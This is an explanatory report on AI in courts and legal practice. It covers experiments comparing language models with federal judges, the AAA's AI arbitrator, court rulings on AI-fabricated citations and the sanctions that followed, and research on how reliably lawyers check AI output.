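Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School have twice given language models the same cases that researchers had earlier given to US federal judges. In the first experiment, reported in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2025), GPT-4o decided an appeal based on a real case from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The four versions of the appeal combined a sympathetic or unsympathetic portrait of the defendant with a lower court decision that either agreed or conflicted with precedent.

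In the second experiment, a judge sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. The accident happened in one of those two states, and the people involved lived in the other. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. South Dakota has a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which here pointed to the shared home state. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, also varied which party was more sympathetic, and gave their judges 50 minutes. Posner and Saran's 2026 follow-up gave the case to several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

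| | War crimes appeal | Car accident |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 31 federal judges, and law students | 61 federal judges |
| Judges and the law | Precedent had no detectable effect | About 77% followed Wyoming's rule, and fewer than half followed South Dakota's standard |
| Judges and sympathy | Strong effect | No detectable effect |
| Models | GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as the students did | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every version |

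The first result for judges is uncertain because only 15 or 16 of them saw each version of the precedent. With groups that small, a gap of up to about 35 percentage points could be due to chance. The precedent was also weak, according to *Decision-making* (Bownds, 2017), so the experiment doesn't show that federal judges disregard strong precedents.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o rule more like a judge by telling it to take sympathy into account and by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a post that Claude drafted and they edited, they suggest that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. A few prompts to one model can't establish that. In the follow-up, some other models did depart from the law.

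In the car accident case, the judges under South Dakota's standard chose the right state slightly less than half the time, a little worse than picking at random. Lutzi (2023) published a summary by the original researchers, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, that helps explain why. Judges meant to apply the looser standard tended to apply the older rule about the place of the accident. Judges under both tests also leaned somewhat towards the plaintiff.

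GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no errors, but the task was narrow. The materials supplied the facts and limited the choice to two states, and judges often leave such technical questions to their clerks. Klerman and Spamann's results had also been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data.

### Does following the rule make a better judge?

The argument for the models starts from equal treatment. If judges follow the rule, people with the same claim get the same result and can work out their position before going to court. Some influences that pull judges away from the rule are also impossible to defend. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. It also cites a better-known finding that favourable parole rulings became rarer as a session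 went on and recovered after a meal break, though other researchers objected that the study overlooked relevant factors.

Posner and Saran draw the opposite conclusion from their first experiment. They argue, in a passage quoted in Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U*, that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o ruled much as students did, so anyone who thinks professionals judge better than students must conclude that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals.

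The comparison with students is weak because experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial or assessing a witness without being better at deciding this particular appeal. A judge who is lenient with likeable defendants is also harsher on unlikeable ones whose legal arguments are just as good. In the car accident case, judges often departed from the law, but not in favour of the more sympathetic party. When they applied a familiar rule instead of the governing one, they seem to have acted out of habit rather than mercy.

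A better argument for discretion is that the law often grants it, through standards like South Dakota's. Posner and Saran count any departure from the legally indicated result as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge who departs from it under a standard may be using discretion the law allows. The judges may therefore have made fewer mistakes under South Dakota's standard than their score suggests. This defence does not apply to the 23% who departed from Wyoming's rule.

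Judges also have lawful ways to respond to a rule they think is bad. Cynthia Norton, the chief bankruptcy judge for western Missouri, told Rapoport that she would "hold my nose" and follow binding authority. She might add a footnote urging the appeals court to reconsider, and she often warns the parties beforehand that they would do better to settle. Bankruptcy judges have a limited power to "do equity", meaning to reach a fair result where strict rules would not. A developer could tell a model to write such footnotes, but getting it to identify which results deserve one would be harder.

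How often a judge follows the rule is thus an incomplete measure of quality, and better measures exist for some decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes research on scoring rules simple enough for a judge to apply mentally when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. These rules reduced unnecessary detention without increasing the share of defendants who failed to appear in court. Outcomes can therefore show whether a rule works better than discretion in pretrial detention, but there is no comparable outcome to show whether Kansas law was the better choice. For criminal judgments, *JusticeAxis* (2026) treats rigid application of rules and ungrounded discretion as opposite faults and scores a model against three reference answers written by lawyers. This method penalises both faults, but it relies on the lawyers' own views of the right balance between them.

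Even a model that judged better by every measure would lack a judge's authority. Judges get their power through public appointment or election, and there are procedures for reversing their decisions and removing them from office. Virginia, for example, removed Judge Shull for flipping a coin to decide a case. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner told an audience in April 2026 that in a close case he would rather have a person "flip the coin", because people could then argue about the result. Posner also doubts that models can learn how judges really decide, because they train on published opinions, the "official story" of the law. But consent can replace part of a judge's public authority, so AI may be adopted first in arbitration, where both sides agree on who will decide.

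### What judicial reasoning requires

The experiments gave the models a ready-made question, but most of the steps that Linna and Linna say are needed to decide a case come earlier. An AI system must establish which court has authority over the dispute before determining which country's law applies. In the European Union, a person with a small cross-border claim may choose a European procedure. In Finland, only the Helsinki District Court handles this procedure, so a system could analyse the claim correctly but send it to the wrong court.

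The system also has to recognise when a special law displaces a general one, which may depend on whether a party counts as a consumer. Special laws often borrow parts of the general law "where applicable", so the system must also decide which parts apply. Linna and Linna expect AI to struggle with the facts that connect a case to a legal system, such as a person's habitual residence. The car accident experiment is evidence that newer models can handle at least one simple version of this problem.

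Judging evidence is even harder, because better legal search does not help a system decide whether a witness is telling the truth or where somebody was on a certain night. In October 2025 the UNC School of Law held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as jurors. The case was fictional but closely followed a real one in which a judge had convicted a juvenile of robbery and an appeals court had upheld the conviction. All three models voted to acquit. One case can't show who was right, and the professor who designed the simulation had represented the defendant in the real case. But the result suggests that replacing the person who weighs the evidence can change the verdict.

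Linna and Linna propose sorting such requirements into normative, doctrinal, evidential and technical categories, and turning each requirement into a testable design obligation. For instance, "apply the law in force at the time" could become a test in which the same facts occur a day before and a day after an amendment. Linna and Linna recommend starting with simple cases, which is roughly what the AAA has done.

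### The AAA's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator became available on November 3, 2025, for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). These cases have no witnesses, so nobody has to judge whether one is lying. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), the AAA built the tool with QuantumBlack, a McKinsey company, trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, and limited it at first to low-value cases.

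Suppose a roofing firm claims $60,000 from a builder. The builder says it owes only $40,000 because the roof was two weeks late. The roofer replies that it was entitled to extra time, because it had warned the builder by email that the tiles were delayed and the contract allows more time after "written notice". The case would go through these steps:

1. Both firms agree to use the AI Arbitrator. If either refuses, the case goes to an ordinary AAA arbitration.
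2. Each firm submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The tool summarises them, and the firms confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The tool produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues. The firms can comment on it for the arbitrator.
4. The tool summarises and then analyses the key issues, such as whether an email counts as written notice. A human arbitrator reviews this work and can give the tool feedback.
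5. The tool drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it where necessary, signs it and issues it.

If the tool gives the wrong date for the email, the roofer can correct it at the second step. But the parties never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award. If the tool concludes that an email is not "written notice" and overlooks a clause that says it is, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award becomes final. Afterwards it may be too late, because US courts can set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, which don't include ordinary legal errors. Letting the parties comment on the analysis would add a few days, but they have the strongest reasons to find its faults.

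The AAA states that a human always decides the outcome. How much the arbitrator decides in practice depends on how closely they check the tool's draft, and people who review fluent text often leave its errors in place. It would help to know how often arbitrators change the tool's proposed result, but the AAA's page doesn't give that figure or the number of cases and awards so far.

Akin Gump reports a projection that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40 to 50%. The AAA's "early results" show cases finishing only 20 to 25% faster, about half the projected gain, which would bring the same 60 to 75 days down to between 45 and 60. The AAA reports cost savings of 35% or more in one place and 35 to 45% in another. Akin Gump attributed the same 20 to 25% and 35% to trials in February 2026, three months after the launch, so these figures can be based on only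 a few live cases. Firms that agree to an AI-assisted process may also have simpler disputes than firms that refuse, which would finish sooner anyway.

A human signature also helps to make the award enforceable. Under the New York Convention, a treaty that most countries have joined, courts enforce foreign awards "made by arbitrators" unless an award violates local public policy. Akin Gump warns that a losing party might argue that an award drafted by software was not made by arbitrators or violates public policy. The firm says the human arbitrator reduces this risk but does not remove it. An award from a fully automated system such as Arbitrus would be more vulnerable to such a challenge. Gandall and colleagues, who are selling Arbitrus, say that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000.

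Gandall and colleagues also predict that mass private adjudication will gradually outcompete public courts. Consent would then be too weak a justification for automated arbitration. Two construction firms that choose the AI Arbitrator for one dispute have made a real choice, but a customer who accepts standard terms naming an automated arbitrator has probably not read them.

### Invented parties in a federal court order

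AI errors have already appeared in public court rulings. On July 20, 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, issued an order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. According to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record, and attributed four phrases to the law that are not in its text.

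The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, backdated it to July 20, and refused to restore the original to the public record, calling the mistakes "clerical". The corrected version still cited a nonexistent decision from another federal appeals court. Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which had reached the public record without the usual review.

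Wingate then issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the case continues. On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, vacated the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case.

An appeals court normally vacates an injunction because the judge got the law wrong or relied on unsupported facts. It reassigns a case much more rarely, usually because the court doubts, or the public would doubt, that the judge can look at the case afresh. The fabrications described above were in the two versions of the temporary order, but the appeal was against the later injunction. The majority also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, which is a more usual reason for vacating. Law360's *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'* links the reassignment to "extraordinarily grave errors" and the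 careless use of AI. The majority therefore more likely vacated the injunction because of the misread precedents and reassigned the case because of the fabrications, though it may have relied on both for each decision.

All three appeals judges agreed on the outcome, but Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, so only two judges endorsed the criticism of Wingate. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and Mississippi can enforce it again in the meantime (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The teachers, students and others who had sued lost their protection, even though the fabrications came from the judge's chambers. The appeals court did not sanction Wingate, whereas lawyers who file invented cases risk fines.

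Other judges have made similar mistakes. The Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) mentions a judge in Oklahoma and a federal judge in New Jersey, who blamed an intern's unauthorised use of ChatGPT. It also cites a March 2026 Northwestern University survey in which more than 60% of responding federal judges had used at least one AI tool in their work, and about 22% did so weekly or daily.

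The New York bill that State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced in November 2026 would let judges keep using AI but would treat "fabricated legal authority" in a judge's order as misconduct. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct would determine how far the judge was to blame and whether the fabrication affected the result, then decide on any sanction. Hinchey plans to push to pass the bill in the 2027 session.

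The bill would not apply to federal judges like Wingate. Even for state judges, it covers only nonexistent statutes and case law. Of the errors in Wingate's orders, only the nonexistent decision clearly fits this definition, because invented parties and witnesses are not legal authority and the misread precedents were real. An advantage of the narrow definition is that a commission can easily establish whether a case exists. If it punished judges for misreading precedents, it would be doing the work of an appeals court and could threaten their independence.

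### Reasons and appeals

US federal rules require a judge who issues a restraining order to state the reasons for it. Wingate's order did, so the state's lawyers could compare those reasons with the record and find errors within two days. If the order had said only that the law was blocked, nobody outside the judge's chambers could have discovered them. European human rights law also requires courts to give reasons, as part of the right to a fair trial. Linna and Linna treat giving reasons as a condition of a legitimate legal system, because the parties, higher courts and the public must be able to check each step of a decision.

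Posner's first objection to AI judges is that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its decision. This matters less than it seems to in an appeal on a point of law, because the higher court reviews the written reasons and can reverse the decision if they are bad. It matters much more for bias, because an appeals court can't detect bias by reading a single well-reasoned judgment, although comparing paired cases can reveal it.

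An appeal protects the parties only if the higher court reaches its own view, which is doubtful if both courts rely on the same model.

### Courts under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as "high-risk" if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case, or if it is intended for similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, fall outside this category. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) makes a similar distinction between core judicial functions and court management in its comparison of Brazil, China and the United States.

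According to Akin Gump, the provider that develops a high-risk system has most of the duties and must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, transparency and security. Users of the system must follow the provider's measures for human oversight, keep logs and report serious incidents. Under the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but humans must still make the final decision. A person affected by a decision can ask the system's user to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

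The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so the original date may not apply.

Whether a system falls within the category depends on its intended purpose, which leaves a gap in coverage where judges' errors have arisen. A tool sold for drafting judgments clearly falls within the category, but a general assistant that a law clerk uses may not, unless the court's use counts as giving the assistant a new purpose.

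## What lawyers must check, and how well checking works

A lawyer who files a document in court is responsible for all of it, even if a colleague or an AI tool wrote every word. Courts have applied this old rule to AI with few changes. The rule protects clients only if the people who review AI drafts find the errors, and lawyers will do that reliably only if checking takes no more time than the AI saves.

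### The signer's duty

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the duty to check filings in civil cases in US federal trial courts. A lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every filing. The signer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and that evidence supports the factual claims or probably will. If the other side wants sanctions, it must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. A judge can also start the process with an order to show cause, which requires the signer to explain why the court should not impose sanctions. Any penalty should go no further than necessary to deter similar conduct.

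Rule 11 covers citations supplied by AI, though it does not mention AI. A lawyer who cites a case without opening it has not made the reasonable inquiry the rule requires, wherever the citation came from. Federal appeals courts have their own disciplinary rule and an inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process.

In July 2024 the American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, explained in Formal Opinion 512 how its model rules of conduct apply to generative AI (GAI). The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand the tools they use, protect clients' confidential information, supervise staff who use AI and be truthful with courts. The amount of checking required "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (quoted by the legal data company Vaquill AI, 2026). Lawyers who bill by the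 hour may charge for the time they spend checking, but not for the time the tool saved.

England's leading ruling is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, from June 2025, in which the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister's written argument in a housing dispute cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on the client's AI research. The court held that lawyers who use AI research must check it against authoritative sources, even if someone else did the research. It referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that penalties for such conduct range from public criticism to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

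Some courts have required lawyers to disclose that they used AI. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring every filer to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) explains in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the court dropped the idea because existing rules already required accurate filings.

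Florida has replaced AI disclosure with a certificate of accuracy. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The court also overrode differing local orders on AI disclosure, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026). The rule's start date is June 15, and courts may also sanction people who represent themselves, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026).

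Florida's approach is better suited to current software. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, so a lawyer may copy an invented case without thinking of it as using AI. A court also doesn't have to prove where an error came from. In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer could not explain them and said nobody had used generative AI to write that part. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the court referred the lawyer for possible discipline without deciding how the cases got there. The Florida wording leaves unclear whether a real case with the right name and page number is "accurately cited" if it doesn't support the argument.

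### *Mata v. Avianca*

The first well-known case began with a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents that would prevent the claim from being dismissed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions involving AI-fabricated material, lists at least six cases they cited that did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named a real judge as a member of the panel, and its citation led to a different case.

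When the court and Avianca's lawyers questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found bad faith mainly because of what the lawyers did after others had raised the problem.

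The ruling briefly made checking harder. Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to it as a warning, and Westlaw and Lexis loaded the opinion's text into their databases, with links to other invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the companies removed the text within a few days. Both now put a notice on decisions that discuss suspect citations.

### *United States v. Farris*

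In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), errors remained in an AI's draft after the lawyer had worked on it. John Farris had pleaded guilty to federal charges and was appealing a sentence increase for a leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. One of Howe's staff uploaded the trial court documents to CoCounsel, the AI tool in Westlaw, which produced a first draft. Howe spent six hours adding to it, and he prepared the reply brief in the same way.

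The briefs cited only real authorities, but they included three quotations that appeared in none of the cited sources and misrepresented two precedents. According to the briefs, the judges' own court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld that increase. The briefs also quoted the court in *United States v. Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant directed anyone, although the defendant had conceded doing so. The judges were already suspicious because the main brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

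Howe's six hours would have been plenty of time to open both opinions. Improving a draft doesn't check it, because a false quotation can read well until someone compares it with the source. Searching each cited text for the quoted words would have exposed all three false quotations, and opening *Washington* to do so would probably have exposed the false account of its result.

The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the authorities that could discipline him. It also ordered new briefs from a new lawyer, so Farris had to wait longer for a decision. The judges accepted that Howe had been candid but did not accept unfamiliarity with the tool as an excuse. They warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal company supplies the software.

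### Invented citations on both sides

Opposing lawyers are usually a strong check because they benefit from exposing invented cases. That check failed in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees in northern Mississippi. In November 2025, Judge Sharion Aycock could not find some of the authorities cited in each side's briefs.

Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who had used AI and a Mississippi lawyer who had not. The Mississippi lawyers admitted they had not reviewed the briefs before signing them or, in one case, before letting a colleague sign for them. On June 8, 2026, Aycock removed all four from the case. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that the Mississippi lawyers had to pay $1,000 each, and the others $2,500 and $3,500. Aycock also barred the out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years and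 warned local counsel against "serving as a rubberstamp".

Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers from Case* (2026) describes a case that suggests a written policy or a warning may achieve little. The city's out-of-state lawyer was a partner in a firm whose AI policy required lawyers to verify citations independently. The other out-of-state lawyer apologised to the court in January and said she had not known AI could invent sources. Two months later, according to the same report, she submitted more AI-generated errors to a bankruptcy court in Louisiana.

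### The Crown Prosecution Service's invented precedent

In England, a senior official whose job was to confirm a prosecution decision missed a false citation supporting it. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, had charged a boy over a serious offence allegedly committed when he was 11. His solicitors asked it to reconsider. On April 21, 2026, a senior prosecutor decided to continue and recorded the reasons, citing a nonexistent 2024 case called *R v J* three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) gives this chronology and adds that the boy's lawyers found the problem only after the CPS disclosed the record on October 7.

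The prosecutor said the citation was a mistaken reference to a real 2009 decision. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that two High Court judges, in a judgment of October 29, called this explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome. The legal issue was whether the principles in the record were correct, and the judges had already rejected the criticisms of them. The judges did not explain in their judgment where *R v J* came from, but the Guardian reported in November that it understood the source to be an AI response to an internet search.

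The CPS already had strict rules requiring a person to check AI output, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's report. It has since reminded staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources. Earlier in 2026 it had also admitted citing AI-invented cases in an extradition appeal.

The court mentioned no sanction in its judgment. The record was an internal document when the prosecutor wrote it, so the duties tied to signing a court filing did not directly apply. Yet a decision to prosecute can do more harm than a weak brief, and the person it affects may never see the reasons for it.

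### Penalties and candour

The law firm Kegler Brown observes that courts agree lawyers must verify AI-generated work but differ on how harshly to respond when they don't. Vaquill AI downloaded Charlotin's database on October 12, 2026, and counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 of which recorded a professional sanction. The median payment was $3,000 among the 158 entries with a dollar figure. These amounts include both fines and orders to pay the other side's costs.

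The largest sanction, $110,204.38, was in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case in which the court found a cover-up. Somebody had deleted the invented cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support. To correct a document, a lawyer who deletes a false citation therefore also has to find real support for the statement or withdraw it.

A lawyer's response after fabricated citations or other errors are found often affects the penalty. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one reply brief. The lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and admitted using AI only when the court asked directly. The court set the sanction at $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been lower if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026,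 the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers for six months. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* notes that they had called nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations typing errors.

Rewarding candour makes sense because courts depend on lawyers to report mistakes that nobody else has seen. But small fines do little to deter careless work if most of it goes unnoticed. If one bad brief in 20 led to the median payment, the expected cost would be $150 per brief, less than many lawyers charge for an hour. Suspension and public embarrassment add to the deterrent, though nobody knows how likely detection is.

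### What a count of caught errors can show

Charlotin's database contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The database itself listed 1,455 on May 17, 2026. Vaquill AI reports that the total was 2,184 on October 10, including 1,492 from the United States.

The total tripled in less than ten months, but Charlotin added decisions at a nearly steady pace, with five or six a day in December and about five a day both before and after mid-May. That pace may be partly limited by how much one person can process, since Charlotin told Bloomberg that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much". US entries involving lawyers have become more common, with 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 by October 12.

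None of these figures is an error rate. A false citation enters the database only if somebody notices it, a court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. A rate would also require the number of AI-assisted filings, which nobody records. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 2% contain a false citation, and courts catch a tenth of those, which produces 20 cases. If lawyers file 40,000 the next year, 1% contain a false citation, and courts catch a fifth of those, the count rises to 80 although the error rate has halved.

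The number of known cases varies by tracker. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had marked 889 decisions and Westlaw 797, according to UNC Law Library. Some decisions already in Charlotin's database involve errors that the court did not identify. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not establish whether a brief contained hallucinations, but an automated checker that Charlotin developed found at least two. Other trackers include cases that may not belong, such as the Nebraska case, which the company Axis Intelligence listed as an AI failure although the court had made no such finding.

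People without a lawyer account for 885 of the US entries, or 59%. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), the British barrister Matthew Lee attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected UK incidents to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers. He warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors.

Most of the US law firms and offices found to have submitted AI-tainted court filings are small. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 cases up to October 2025 and found that half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices and another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers. Small practices make up much of the US legal profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if all lawyers were equally careless. They also have fewer colleagues to check a brief, while a large firm may catch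 its errors before anyone outside sees them. The cases don't show how much each factor contributes. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of the 34 cases that named a tool.

### Do people catch an AI's mistakes?

Unlike court records, experiments can compare people working with and without AI. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2023) randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Graders who did not know which students had used it found only slight and inconsistent improvements in quality, but the students with GPT-4 worked much faster. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained most.

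Newer tools improved quality too. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues had upper-level law students do six tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal product that searches a database before it answers. Productivity, which combines quality with speed, rose significantly in five of the six tasks. The significant gains ranged from 34% to 140% with o1-preview and from 38% to 115% with Vincent AI.

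The finding on hallucinations is better evidence about review. Students who used o1-preview submitted some work containing invented material, while those who used Vincent AI submitted about as little of it as those without AI. The students could have removed the errors before submitting, so human review did not make the two tools equally safe. Both products are now old, and the students might have been more careful if they had risked sanctions. BenGER's participants showed a similar weakness, since with AI they scored only about as well as the leading models did alone.

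Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's output automation bias. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed decades of research, much of it on aviation, and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions do not prevent it. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

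More accurate AI tools can lead lawyers to check less carefully. If an AI gets one citation in 20 wrong, a lawyer who checks a brief with 20 citations will usually find an error. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, the lawyer will find about one error in every 50 briefs, and checking will feel pointless long before then. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reported that recruiters who received better AI advice paid less attention to it and judged job applications less accurately than those who received worse advice. A law firm could still be safer with the more accurate tool because it makes fewer errors, but its lawyers may catch a smaller share of them.

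Changing the order in which lawyers check a draft may help more than reminding them to be careful. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by deciding for themselves first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them least. A lawyer could do the same by reading *Washington* and writing down its result before looking at the draft's account of it. None of these three studies involved lawyers reviewing court filings, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to that work.

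### When checking uses up the time saved

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that AI often has negligible net value for lawyers. Lawyers owe courts honesty and accuracy, but AI output has no dependable connection to the truth, so someone must verify it by hand. The more work a lawyer gives to AI, the longer this verification takes, which offsets the time saved.

Suppose a brief with 20 authorities takes 20 hours to research and write without AI. With AI, the lawyer spends six hours prompting and revising. If it takes half an hour to read each authority closely enough to confirm that it supports the point it is cited for, checking takes ten hours and the lawyer saves four. At 45 minutes per authority, checking takes 15 hours and the brief takes an hour longer than without AI.

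The trials found large gains in speed, but they do not refute this argument. Their timings include only as much checking as the students chose to do, and some of the students' work still contained invented material. The timings also leave out the extra work for other people. In a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), Lee says that barristers now spend time checking whether authorities in case papers are real. Judges make the same complaint. So even when a lawyer saves time on a brief, the legal system as a whole may lose time.

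The main reply is that lawyers can automate some checks and concentrate on the rest. Software can confirm that a case exists, search it for quoted words and open it at the cited page. Suppose this cuts the reading time for 12 routine authorities to 15 minutes each, and the lawyer still spends half an hour on each of the eight that the argument depends on. Checking then takes seven hours instead of ten, and the total saving rises from four hours to seven.

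Letting software decide which citations a person may skip is riskier. In the test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, an agent running GPT-5 found 84% of planted errors. If a brief contained two errors and the lawyer opened only the citations the agent flagged, at least one error would get through about 29% of the time, assuming the agent missed errors independently. A lawyer who instead opened five of the 20 authorities at random would do worse, with a 55% chance of missing both errors.

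Sampling makes more sense for large, repetitive jobs. Formal Opinion 512 gives the example of a lawyer using a tool to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate, they would not necessarily have to review every contract. If 100 checked summaries contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. That may be good enough for deciding which contracts to read closely, but not for telling a court that every citation is accurate.

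Missing authorities are the hardest errors to check for, because finding them means researching the question again. If the lawyer doesn't already know that area of law, this may take as long as the work the AI was supposed to replace.

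## Who answers when no lawyer stands between the AI and the client

A lawyer who misses a deadline because of an AI error can be disciplined, and usually has insurance that pays the client. A person who gets legal advice directly from an AI may have neither protection. They have to rely on general rules about negligence, contracts and defective products, most of which are older than software that answers legal questions.

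Suppose Lena breaks her wrist on a loose step at a city library in California on January 10, 2025. She subscribes to ClaimHelp, an invented service that runs on a large AI company's model, and asks how long she has to sue. ClaimHelp answers that she has two years. That is California's general limit for injury lawsuits, but anyone seeking compensation from a city must first send it a claim within six months. Lena sends hers in March 2026, after the one-year deadline for requesting permission to file late has also passed. The city rejects her claim, which was worth $40,000.

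### Proving that the answer caused the loss

To win a negligence case, Lena must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by acting carelessly, and that the breach caused her a loss the law compensates. Duty and breach depend on whom she sues, but causation is much the same for every defendant.

She first has to show what the service told her. A saved copy of the chat would do, but if she has none, asking again might produce a different answer. She must then show that she would have filed on time if she had known the deadline, and that she would have won.

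When a lawyer misses a deadline, US courts usually require the client to prove that the lost claim would probably have succeeded. If they applied this rule to ClaimHelp, Lena would get nothing for a 40% chance of winning against the city and the full $40,000 for a 60% chance. English courts value the lost chance instead, so a 40% chance of winning £40,000 would be worth about £16,000.

### The user's own responsibility

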